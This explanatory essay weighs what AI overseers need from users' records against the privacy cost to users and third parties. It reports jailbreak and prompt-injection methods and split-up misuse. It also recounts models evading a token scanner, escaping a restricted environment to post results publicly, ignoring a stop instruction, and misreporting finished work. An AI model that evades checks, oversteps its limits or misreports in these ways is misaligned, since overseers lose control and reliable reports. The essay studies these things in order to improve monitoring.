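# Getting users to share the information that AI oversight needs, and what it costs their privacy

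## What overseeing an AI system in use requires from its users

Companies that build AI systems test them before release by giving them difficult or dangerous requests, and try to fix the faults they find. After release, people use the systems for things no tester thought of, connect them to other software, and leave them working for hours with nobody watching. Overseeing an AI system in use means checking how it behaves under those conditions. An overseer is whoever does the checking, whether the system's developer, a business that deploys it, a regulator, an outside researcher, or an automated monitor, which is software that checks the system as it runs.

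An AI system still needs to be checked in use, even after good testing. Alan Chan, in *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 post for the research organisation GovAI, argues that a developer is unlikely to find and fix every safety problem before release, and that new problems can appear when users give a system new tools. OpenAI says in *How we think about safety and alignment* that its assessments before and after deployment show it hazards as they emerge in real-world use.

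Testers can usually read everything in a test, because they invented the customer and the emails in it. Records of real use contain real people's information, including what they asked, what they uploaded, and who wrote to them. Most of this information belongs to the users, who have reasons to keep it private. An overseer's ability to see it is called *information access*. Saying that a company "has access" to user data is vague unless one also specifies what the company sees, for how long, which people or programs look at it, and for what purpose.

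### What the record contains

The most familiar part is the text of the user's prompts and the system's outputs. Agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, add records of the actions they take with tools, such as searches, bookings, messages and computer commands. Berrick (2025), in *Minding Mindful Machines*, an issue brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that some agents take screenshots of the user's browser window, from which a viewer could infer intimate details, and that logs of an agent's actions may themselves count as personal data in law.

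Many systems also keep a memory, a store of notes that carries over from one conversation to the next. Connected accounts, such as email or a calendar, supply information to both the conversation and the memory. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, disconnecting an app does not delete the chats or memories that already contain its information. The data collected can also identify the user. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* lists names, dates of birth, payment details, internet addresses, device identifiers and location among the data the company collects. If a user connects an address book, OpenAI also uploads contact details of people who have never used its services.

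The company that runs an agent is in the best position to see all this. Chan notes that it tends to have access to all of the agent's inputs and outputs, though it may choose not to look at them, for privacy or other reasons. Regulators and researchers have to get the record from that company or from the users. If a user runs an agent on their own hardware, there may be no outside record.

### A person and her agent

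Ruth, a hypothetical user, has an always-on agent that reads her email, calendar and bank account. It answers routine messages, moves appointments and looks for bills that seem wrong, but it cannot make payments.

Ruth is invented, but products of this sort are on sale. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots". OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes them as always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across the apps a user chooses to connect. Their tasks include scheduling, travel arrangements and budgeting, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) treats them as a rival to a Meta product. The bank account is realistic too, since ChatGPT can already view balances, transactions and debts if the user connects an account, though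 it cannot move money, as Gulf News reported in *Users can track spending, subscriptions and investments inside ChatGPT*. Berrick expects agents to be most valuable for tasks that involve sensitive accounts, like managing someone's email, calendar or finances.

Suppose the agent tells Ruth that it has cancelled her second home insurance policy because it duplicated the first. What would someone have to see to know that the agent behaved well?

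The overseer can't tell from the message whether it is true, because a false one would read the same. It needs Ruth's instructions to learn whether the agent had permission to cancel anything without asking. It needs the tool actions because the agent may have drafted a letter to the insurer, failed to send it, and reported the job as done. It needs the two policies in her inbox because the second may have covered her mother's flat and not been a duplicate. The bank record would show whether the payments stopped. A mistaken cancellation might do no harm until a pipe burst in the flat five months later. Chan argues for activity logs, which are stored records of what an agent took in and did, because people may recognise some harmful behaviour only long after it happened.

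While looking for an answer, the overseer has also learned other things about Ruth and her family. The flat is empty because Ruth's mother is in hospital. In the same email thread, Ruth's sister mentions that she is leaving her husband. The bank statement that shows the insurance payments also shows a weekly payment to a therapist. Ruth may have agreed to all this when she set up the agent, but her mother and sister did not. Economists would call the effect on them a *data externality*, because one person's disclosure changes what becomes known about others. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* acknowledges that, to summarise an email from a named contact, the company processes personal data about other people that the user has given its assistant.

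An overseer can often work with less information, depending on which failure it is looking for. Chan suggests limiting oversight to high-stakes areas such as finance and law, or recording only that an agent used a certain tool, without the exact inputs and outputs. In Ruth's case, a log of tool use alone would be enough to show that the agent wrote to an insurer without her approval, but a person or program would have to read the policies to discover that they were different.

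### Who sees what by default

Looking back at the insurance episode first requires *retention*, the keeping of prompts and outputs for a stated period after the system has answered. Providers keep some of this material in *abuse-monitoring logs*, records they use to find breaches of their rules. In *automated review*, only software reads the data, and it flags some of it. In *human review*, a person reads the data, usually after an automated flag. The difference matters to most users, who may mind a stranger reading their email much more than a program scanning it.

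On a consumer plan, the provider is the main overseer. OpenAI monitors users' content to prevent fraud and misuse. It also allows authorised staff and contractors to read that content to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. By default, employees of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, cannot open a conversation unless the user shares it as feedback or the company's Trust & Safety team needs it to enforce the usage rules. If users let Anthropic train on their chats, a small number of training staff can also read them, but the company removes the link to the user's ID before any review, as it explains in *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. At Google, human reviewers read a subset of chats with its assistant Gemini, partly to judge whether the answers were inaccurate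 or harmful, and the company asks users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see.

The privacy settings on these accounts mostly govern training and personalisation. Turning off Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting stops Google from training on a user's future chats, unless the user sends feedback. Google still keeps those chats for 72 hours and may still use human reviewers to protect its users and the public. OpenAI may keep a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days for safety.

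A business plan moves much of the access from the provider to the customer. Google promises organisations on its Workspace plans that nobody outside the organisation will review their content or train models on it without permission. The organisation's administrators decide how long to keep conversations and have audit logs of how staff use Gemini. At OpenAI, what an employer can see depends on the plan. OpenAI says in its help pages that an administrator of a ChatGPT Business workspace does not automatically gain access to members' ordinary private conversations, while authorised administrators on eligible Enterprise and Edu plans can obtain records of conversations and app activity. In its privacy policy, however, OpenAI warns anyone who joins an enterprise or business account that its administrators may be able to access their content. If Ruth's employer supplied her agent, a colleague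 might be able to read about her mother.

Businesses that build AI into their software usually reach the model through an API, a connection between programs. By default, OpenAI logs this traffic to monitor for abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Anthropic sets a similar limit in *How long do you store my organization's data?* Some business customers can get *zero data retention* (ZDR), a promise that the provider will not keep their prompts and outputs after processing a request. Individuals on consumer plans have no equivalent.

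| Service | How long the provider keeps chats by default | What it may keep longer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT, personal account | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Content it needs for security or legal reasons |
| Anthropic: Claude, personal account | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats, up to 2 years; de-identified training data, up to 5 years |
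| Google: Gemini, personal account | 18 months | Chats that a reviewer has read, up to 3 years, even if the user deletes them |
| OpenAI: API | Up to 30 days in the abuse-monitoring log | Content it needs for legal reasons or to prevent harm |
| Anthropic: API | Up to 30 days | Flagged content, up to 2 years |
| Google: Gemini app, Workspace account | 18 months | Up to 36 months, if the administrator chooses |

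ZDR is less absolute than its name suggests. OpenAI grants it only to customers it has approved, makes those customers responsible for their own users' compliance with its rules, and still keeps any image that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. ZDR also doesn't prevent a provider from examining requests as they arrive. Where Anthropic allows ZDR on its most capable models, its real-time safety classifiers, which are programs that sort requests by risk, still apply to all traffic, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. But under ZDR the provider can't go back to past requests or compare today's request with last week's. For that reason, Anthropic has normally required thirty-day retention for those models since June 2026.

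Providers have begun to offer arrangements between full retention and none. One is *customer-held storage*, which keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Another is the *safety signal*, a short report that says some type of risky activity has occurred but omits the underlying text.

### Misuse and model failure

Overseeing an AI system can involve *misuse detection*, the search for users who try to do harm with the system, and *model-failure detection*, the search for harmful or disobedient behaviour by the system itself, whatever the user intended. Providers often group both under safety, but the two searches require different data from different people.

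To detect misuse, an overseer needs data from many accounts over weeks, with enough identifying information to tell when several accounts belong to one person. One technique for getting round a model's safeguards, Best-of-N jailbreaking, consists of sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, each of which looks minor alone, in the hope that one gets through. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as a reason to keep prompts and outputs for a time and analyse them together, and adds that espionage and extortion campaigns show up only across many requests. The overseer cannot rely on volunteers, because the people it wants to find will refuse or go elsewhere. So the search has to cover everyone, and nearly all of them, including Ruth, have done nothing wrong.

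To investigate model failure, overseers need detailed records of individual tasks. Finding out whether Ruth's agent misreported the cancellation requires the whole history of that task, including what the agent read and what happened afterwards, but hardly requires her name. Ruth is also the likely victim, so she has some reason to want the check made, and she knows things that no log contains, such as whose flat it was. A developer could learn a lot about how its agent fails from a sample of willing users. However, such a sample suffers from *opt-in selection*, the difference between people who agree to observation and people who refuse. If the people with the most delicate correspondence refuse, the developer learns least about how the agent handles delicate correspondence.

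Chan makes a related distinction about people who run agents on their own computers. They could install monitoring software themselves to catch an agent's misbehaviour, but self-monitoring would not stop a user who intends harm.

Some cases are hard to place on one side of the division. A stranger might send Ruth an email with hidden instructions that trick her agent into forwarding her bank statements. The stranger intended the harm, but Ruth, the agent's user, did not, so the case counts as a model failure. The evidence is in her inbox.

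By default, OpenAI and Anthropic monitor mainly for misuse. OpenAI says it needs its abuse-monitoring logs to enforce its usage policies and mitigate harmful uses of AI, and at Anthropic people typically review retained business data when software flags content for potential harm. A polite message about a cancelled insurance policy breaks no usage policy, and there is no obvious reason for such a filter to flag it. Google's reviewers assess the quality of answers, which is closer to looking for model failure. But a reviewer who could see only one chat, and not the inbox or the bank account, could not tell that the agent was wrong either. Thirty days of retention may be enough to spot a spate of jailbreak attempts, but it would have run out four months before the pipe burst.

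Closer oversight of agents like Ruth's would therefore mean asking her to share more than providers now routinely examine, and asking businesses for records that some have paid lawyers to keep from providers. Why would either grant that access? And should anyone ask them to, when the record also includes details about a mother and a sister who were never consulted?

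## What more information lets an overseer detect

How much information to ask Ruth, or a business, to share depends on what the extra information would let an overseer detect. The overseer's access can range from a single request to everything the user has connected. At each wider level of access, the overseer can detect some failures and misuse that it would miss at a narrower one.

### From one request to a whole inbox

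An overseer needs only a single request and its response to detect misuse when the request is plainly harmful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company's classifier for biological risks blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. A monitor can run this kind of check as soon as a request arrives and then discard the text.

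The next level is the session, meaning one conversation or one continuous task. Suppose a user tells an agent to stop deleting files and it carries on. Each deletion looks like the ones the user had asked for, so an overseer needs to see the instruction to stop in order to recognize the failure. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives this kind of disobedience as an example of a risk that develops over a task. A session can also expose a user who is trying to wear down a system's safeguards. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for near-copies of requests the system has already refused, and for sudden shifts from innocent questions to requests for sensitive data.

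OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a failure of this sort on one of its own staff's tasks. An internal model, asked to solve a problem, tried to get other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked it for carrying a login token, so the model disguised the token to get it through. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so OpenAI concluded that a monitor also has to assess what outcome a sequence of actions is working toward.

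Reading a whole session helps only if the monitor looks for the right thing. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) built a collection of about 6,200 transcripts and tested 17 monitor set-ups. In some transcripts the user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, in others a compromised tool had given the agent a malicious instruction, and many were harmless controls. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on the split requests and 0.99 on the malicious instructions. Monitors that judged content scored 0.52 on the malicious instructions. If such an instruction got Ruth's agent to forward her bank statement to a stranger, the harm would come from sending the statement rather than from anything in its text.

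With many sessions from one account, an overseer can recognise a harmful project that the user has spread over separate conversations. Anthropic found a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau using Claude to buy European-made technology through intermediaries, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The manager asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier lookups, which Anthropic calls "individually mundane". Many sessions also help an overseer detect stolen credentials, because it needs to know how an account's owner normally behaves to notice that someone else is using the account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. In one case, extortionists used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

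An overseer can detect coordination by comparing many accounts. Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba conducted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 as part of a campaign to train its own models on Claude's reasoning. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account. An honest customer running agents might produce as many, so the volume from one account might not reveal the campaign.

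At the widest level, an overseer sees the user's connected data and stated intentions, which it needs when the conversation alone can't settle what is going on. A China-based studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 real people within two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing product, and Anthropic says the deception was not visible inside any exchange. But the developers' documentation described a feature that came on only while an app store was reviewing the app. For a personal agent, the relevant facts are what was in Ruth's inbox and what she wanted. OpenAI says that users of its dots set goals and rules for what the agent may do alone, and that a separate check runs before it acts. Anyone who later wants to know whether that check worked needs to see the rules.

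### How weak signs add up

The case for keeping many sessions rests on some simple arithmetic. Suppose one account in 100,000 is a front for some serious misuse, and an overseer notices a kind of session that is three times as likely to come from a misuser as from anyone else. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by three for each such session:

odds after *n* sessions = (1 / 100,000) × 3ⁿ

After one session the odds are 3 to 100,000, which is too low for any sensible overseer to act on. After ten, the multiplier is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, so the odds are 59,049 to 100,000, a probability of about 37%. A monitor that judges each session alone and keeps no record of it would calculate odds of 3 to 100,000 all ten times.

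The probability that an account belongs to a misuser is only 0.24% after five sessions but 84% after twelve, so how long logs are kept can matter a great deal. If a misuser spreads ten sessions evenly over two months, a thirty-day log will hold only about five of them at a time, and the probability will stay at about 0.24%. A log that held all ten would raise it to 37%, but most of the accounts an overseer stopped at that level would still belong to innocent people.

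All this assumes that the sessions are independent, meaning that one suspicious-looking session doesn't make an innocent user more likely to have another. But a virologist who asks about a virus on Monday will probably ask about it again on Tuesday. If her job explains all ten sessions, they provide little more evidence than one, and the odds stay near 3 in 100,000. In an intermediate case, the first session might multiply the odds by 3 and each of the other nine by only 1.5, which gives about 115 in 100,000, or 0.12%. An overseer who wrongly treated those sessions as independent would overstate the probability about three hundred times, mainly for specialists, who have innocent reasons to keep returning to a dangerous subject.

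Dependence can also hide misuse. If each piece of a carefully divided project is as common among innocent users as among guilty ones, every multiplier is 1 and so is their product. The combination reveals the project, because few innocent users ask for all the pieces. An overseer therefore has to compare the content of the sessions, since a running total of their separate scores would miss the combination. *Magnet* (2026), a study of misuse that accumulates across sessions, found that spreading misuse across sessions worked in several subject areas and model families, and that detectors confined to one session missed it. Compressing the history into a single measure also worked badly, because noisy content could obscure the signal. The study recommends that overseers focus less on guessing a user's intent and more on tracking what the user has got the system to produce over time.

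Nobody outside the companies knows how common such divided projects are. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) showed that they can work in experiments, but it could not estimate how often they happen without private logs of real use. It also warns that someone misusing AI could bury the pieces among unrelated questions or spread them over several accounts or providers. If they use several providers, the records kept by any one company would miss part of the project.

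### Identifiers, monitors and logs

"Visibility into AI Agents", a 2024 paper by Chan and eleven co-authors, defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. It considers three ways to get that information, which are agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Each can be more or less intrusive.

An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's actions, such as a line in the request it sends to a bank's software. The simplest kind shows only that an agent is involved. A label that identifies a particular agent is more useful, because a regulator who hears of a scam can ask the company running that agent to investigate or shut it down. The label can also come with an "agent card", which might list the agent's tools and permissions, the goals its user has set, and who the user is. These details would help an investigator a lot, but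 they would also reveal a lot about the user to any stranger who saw them.

In real-time monitoring, which is possible even under ZDR, software checks the agent's activity as it happens and can pause the agent. It suits clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on sending out certain data. A monitor can also combine the activity of several agents, for example to detect that their prices are moving together. But it can act only on problems it can detect at the time.

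Activity logs help overseers detect problems that emerge only over time. Chan and co-authors imagine an agent that recruits staff for a company over a long period. If it is biased, the worst effects may be visible only in the combined hiring data of many companies. The logs may therefore have to be kept after the agent is retired, and an overseer may have to link them to the logs of the agent that replaced it. Logs can range from brief summaries to a record of everything the agent did. More detailed logs are more informative but also more intrusive, and the more an agent does for someone, the more its log reveals about that person's life. The paper suggests giving each overseer the least detail that will serve its purpose. Many overseers would need only totals or records without names, and would have to show a compelling need to see a named user's records.

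These measures work best when a company runs the agent, so the paper also considers ways to oversee people who run their own. Cloud providers could notice customers who run very large numbers of agents, and services such as banks could turn away agents without identifiers. Both methods could miss agents, since a small deployment may not stand out and an agent can use a website while posing as a human. Cloud monitoring also carries a danger, because a handful of companies supply most cloud computing and monitoring all their customers would come close to monitoring society. Voluntary standards would be less intrusive, but people who misuse agents would ignore them.

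Chan and co-authors wanted more research before anyone adopted these measures, but companies already use some of them. Agent logs are now common in monitoring, according to *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats lasting agent IDs and logs of the full chain of actions as foundational, and notes that AIUC-1, an industry standard for agents, requires such logs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Idira, a commercial identity system that Palo Alto Networks launched in May 2026. Idira keeps an inventory of a company's agents, gives each one credentials for a single task, and revokes them when the task ends.

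So far, governments have mostly issued guidance and standards. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026 and took comments that spring on a paper about agent identity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Chinese standards documents on agent identity codes, and joint guidance on agents from the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Practice lags behind these efforts. In a Deloitte survey cited by *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, and 21% had a mature system for governing them. Much of what now exists helps companies keep track of their own agents, but does much less to give regulators or the public the wider picture that Chan and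 co-authors had in mind.

### What wider views have caught

Most of the public evidence from real use comes from Anthropic. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million accounts banned between July and December 2025, but that total does not show how many bans depended on stored data. The individual investigations are more helpful. In some 2025 cases, Anthropic used classifiers and software that summarises large volumes of conversations to find patterns of misuse. In 2026 it searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have served weapons work.

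The blocked grant application shows how checking a single request and investigating more widely can work together. The classifier blocked the request without using any history. Anthropic then investigated and found that such requests normally came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform used a ZDR service to hide what the scientists wrote, but its developers also used Claude through accounts outside that service. In those accounts, Anthropic could see them discussing their customers and building a way to send refused prompts to a competitor's model. After the bans, the developers were back within days and the scientists kept reaching Claude through ZDR partners.

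In two other cases, researchers worked on toxins that could lead to medicines or to weapons, and the classifier let nearly all of the work through. Anthropic designed it this way because a stricter filter would also have blocked useful medical research. The company concludes that a classifier can't reliably determine intent in such fields. It wants to retain data, but also to check who users are and where they work. Verifying a toxin researcher's employer might do more to establish their intent than another month of transcripts.

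Looking at accounts as a whole also changes which attackers seem dangerous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations of attack techniques and gave each account a risk score. The number of techniques an attacker used was only weakly correlated with the score (0.27). The highest-risk attacker used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk attackers, but had set up an agent to link the stages of an attack and carry out most of them by itself, which would not be visible in a list of separate requests. However, Anthropic had already caught all 832, and the researchers chose them because their records were detailed, so the study can't be used to estimate how many more attackers Anthropic would have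 found by looking at whole accounts.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published no measure of how much retention improves detection. Anthropic says it is "not sufficient" to check each interaction separately and then discard it, but it does not report how many attacks it has caught by examining interactions over a longer period, either in its announcement of customer-held storage or in its retention policy. OpenAI makes a similar argument for Private Safety Processing, its system for checking related interactions without staff reading them, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details were not public when OpenAI announced it. A fair test would run the same detectors on the same traffic, first one request at a time, then in whole sessions, then over thirty days, and count the confirmed cases each time. The companies have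 the data to do this. Until they do, outsiders have a plausible argument and a set of striking cases that Anthropic chose for being notable and published while defending its own retention rule.

The closest available measurement is of how ChatGPT responds to people at risk. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes on earlier warning signs, which the system keeps for a limited time and consults in later conversations. In tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Within one long conversation, they improved by 16% and 50% respectively. The results are encouraging, but the conversations were simulations of high-risk cases, and OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. It also retrained the model, so the longer memory doesn't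 explain all of the gain. Figures from live use are even harder to interpret. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline to compare them with, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

### Whether something less would do

An overseer has little excuse for asking for users' private data if it could learn the same things without it. For misuse, the alternatives are limited, because tests and volunteers won't reveal who is misusing a model now. Some leads do come from other sources, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and open sources among the ways the company finds suspicious activity. Public information also helps with broad trends. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 publicly available tools that agents can connect to. Such tools can give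 early warning, as when a cryptocurrency wallet for agents appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in January 2025, months before surveys would have picked it up. But public tools don't reveal private ones, or what any particular user did. Providers' own data covers far more, though according to the study, providers probably don't monitor the highest-stakes uses either.

Substitutes do better at finding failures of the model itself. The simplest is more rigorous testing before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, argue that this falls short because most tests cover too few situations, don't resemble real use, and are recognisable to the model as tests. They instead take real conversations from an earlier model, remove the identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million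 conversations this way, all from ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve its models. The method predicted failure rates after release better than a comparison based on deliberately difficult conversations. It still uses private data, but not names or data from users who have opted out.

An outside researcher can't get even that, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of them, counted 19 kinds of bad behaviour, and compared the rates with those in private traffic. For three recent models, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. If the true rate was 1 in 10,000, a typical estimate might be 1 in 3,000 or 1 in 30,000. These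 estimates are rough, but they can separate common failures from rare ones, and they are surprisingly good for chats two or three years out of date.

Simulated users performed well too, at least for ranking models. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, generates artificial conversations meant to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll compared its published scores with their own WildChat results for 11 models, and the two methods agreed on which model ranked higher in 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll can't tell whether this means that old public chats reveal a model's tendency toward serious misbehaviour, or that Petri's scores mostly reflect common faults such as making things up.

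The substitutes are much weaker for agents. Six of the 19 behaviours were the most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting whether work is complete. Ruth's agent would have done the latter if it had never sent the letter to the insurer. Prediction errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and hardly any of those resemble a long task with tools.

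Developers can fill part of this gap by monitoring how their own staff use their models. OpenAI's existing tests missed failures in its long-running model that appeared when employees used it. In one case, the model was told to post results only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its restricted environment so that it could post them on a public website. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and replayed some of them with a monitor that followed the whole task. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. AI News reported that OpenAI also monitored tens of millions of its staff's coding-agent runs over five months. That monitoring produced about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level, and it caught more than employees had reported.

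So a developer can learn a good deal about agents before it looks at any customer's data. But its engineers mostly use them to write code on company systems, and good behavior there doesn't show that an agent can tell a duplicate insurance policy from the one on Ruth's mother's flat. Volunteers, paid or unpaid, could provide more varied tasks, though people who opt in may not be typical of all users. WildChat's contributors shared their transcripts in return for free use of a chatbot. A similar collection for personal agents would need people willing to share their inboxes as well.

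## What users and other people lose when their data is watched

People disagree about what users lose when they share an inbox with an overseer. Some would object only if a stranger read their messages, while others would object to having no say in the matter, even if nobody ever looked. A safeguard that addresses one of these objections may do nothing about the other.

### Secrecy, control and context

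In *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) draw on three philosophical accounts of privacy. On the secrecy account, people have privacy to the extent that others lack access to information about them. On the control account, they have it to the extent that they decide who gets the information and what happens to it. On the third account, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's *contextual integrity*, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone gave it. Those norms depend on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the conditions for sharing it. A doctor may discuss a patient's illness with a colleague who is treating the patient, but not with a stranger at a party.

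Suppose an employee of the company that runs Ruth's agent opens the email thread about her insurance to check whether the agent cancelled the right policy. On the secrecy account, Ruth, her mother and her sister have all lost some privacy, because a stranger now knows about the hospital and the marriage. On the control account, the loss depends on what led the employee to read the thread. Ruth lost no control if she asked for the check herself, but she lost some if the company relied on a clause in terms she had never read. Her sister had no say either way. On contextual integrity, the loss depends on what people expect of someone who handles another person's correspondence. Ruth would expect the manager of a human assistant to look at a disputed letter to an insurer, but not to read on about her sister's husband.

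The accounts differ most when only software reads the data. Register and colleagues distinguish weak access, in which someone or something acquires personal information, from strong access, in which a subject perceives or understands it. Some philosophers think that only strong access takes away privacy in itself. On that view, a monitor that scans Ruth's inbox and flags nothing leaves her secrecy intact. The scan could still harm her through its consequences, because a program can reject a mortgage application that no person has seen. And if AI systems can understand what they read, which is unsettled, scanning by software alone could also take away privacy in itself.

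On the control account, a scan that Ruth can't refuse is a loss even if no one ever sees the result. Under contextual integrity, the answer is less clear. Spam filters also read every email, but few people object, because the filters serve the inbox's owner and email users have long expected them. A safety monitor that reports to an AI company sends information to a new recipient for a new purpose, and people don't yet have settled expectations about it.

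Contextual integrity can permit new flows of information. Nissenbaum's method is to identify which norm a flow would break, then weigh how the flow would affect the purposes of the setting and other values, including public safety. So an overseer can justify reading something that people did not expect it to read, but it has to make the case for that particular kind of reading, and a general appeal to safety would not be enough.

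Users seem to care more about how their conversations are shared than about who receives them or why. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Each participant judged 30 scenarios in which someone shared their conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details and found that consent, anonymity and the removal of personal information changed people's judgments. The recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect, although the recipients included a hospital and an insurance company, and the purposes ranged from personalised advertising to fighting terrorism and studying the risks of AI.

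This is some evidence against contextual integrity, which implies that the recipient should matter a lot. It also suggests that overseers may be wrong to expect people to share more because the purpose is safety. However, people who read thirty similar scenarios in a row may start to skim for the word "consent", so the survey doesn't prove that purpose is irrelevant to them.

### Strangers reading

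In September 2026 the news site 404 Media revealed Project Lily, for which OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) drew on leaked documents and prompts from real users. The contractors, who sometimes saw whole conversations, rated and criticised the chatbot's replies. They did not see usernames, and OpenAI said it tried to remove personal information beforehand but acknowledged that sensitive details could get through. The reviewers also received a summary of what ChatGPT remembered about the user, such as hobbies, background and possibly location, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). A conversation about a divorce may not identify anyone by itself, but it might if the reader also knows the person's town and hobbies.

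Project Lily's reviewers evaluated the model by checking whether a reply answered the question and whether it was condescending, sycophantic or full of emojis. Separate safety monitoring teams look for threats of harm or self-harm. The two purposes overlap a little, since a chatbot that flatters a user in crisis can be dangerous, but it would be wrong to cite the project as a misuse of safety data.

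It still matters for trust in safety monitoring, because users can't see which team has opened a conversation or why. OpenAI's privacy terms allowed this kind of reading unless users opted out, but someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. People who learn they technically agreed to this may reasonably wonder what else they have agreed to, and may not believe the next company that asks for their inbox and promises to use it only for safety.

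People also confide readily in chatbots. The Prindle Institute (2026), an American ethics centre, points out that people tell machines about drugs, crime and suicidal thoughts because they feel anonymous and unjudged, and that the conversational format makes it easy to forget that a company receives everything they say. According to Tech Times UK, users routinely ask ChatGPT to keep a secret.

### How often a flag is wrong

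In safety monitoring, a person usually reads a conversation only after software has flagged it. The number of innocent people whose conversations get read depends heavily on how rare the harm is. Suppose users have 100 million conversations, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. A detector catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

harmful conversations flagged = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

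innocent conversations flagged = 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

share of flags that are right = 990 / (990 + 99,999) ≈ 1%

The detector wrongly flags only one innocent conversation in a thousand, but there are nearly 100,000 innocent conversations for every harmful one. A reviewer who read every flagged conversation would therefore read about a hundred innocent ones for each harmful one. If the harm were a hundred times as common, about half the flags would be correct.

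The people a detector wrongly flags are unlikely to be typical users. A detector for self-harm will tend to flag people in despair, and one for biological weapons will flag virologists, so reviewers will see a disproportionate share of painful or commercially valuable material. A flag can also have lasting effects. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic may keep flagged content for two years, and its approved reviewers can read it during that time.

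An overseer can reply that nobody has to read all 100,000, because it can pass the flagged conversations through more automated stages and show people only what is left. Suppose each later stage passes on 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and 1% of the innocent ones.

| Automated stages before a person reads | Harmful conversations read | Innocent conversations read | Harmful conversations missed | Share of flags that are right |
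|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 990 | about 100,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Two | 891 | about 1,000 | 109 | 47% |
| Three | 802 | about 10 | 198 | 99% |

This is a good reply. Two extra stages keep human readers out of the conversations of nearly everyone who did nothing wrong. But the overseer now misses 198 harmful conversations instead of 10, and whether that is acceptable depends on what they contain. It would be well worth missing another 188 people who wanted help writing spam to protect the privacy of 100,000 others, but it might not be worth missing one who was making a pathogen.

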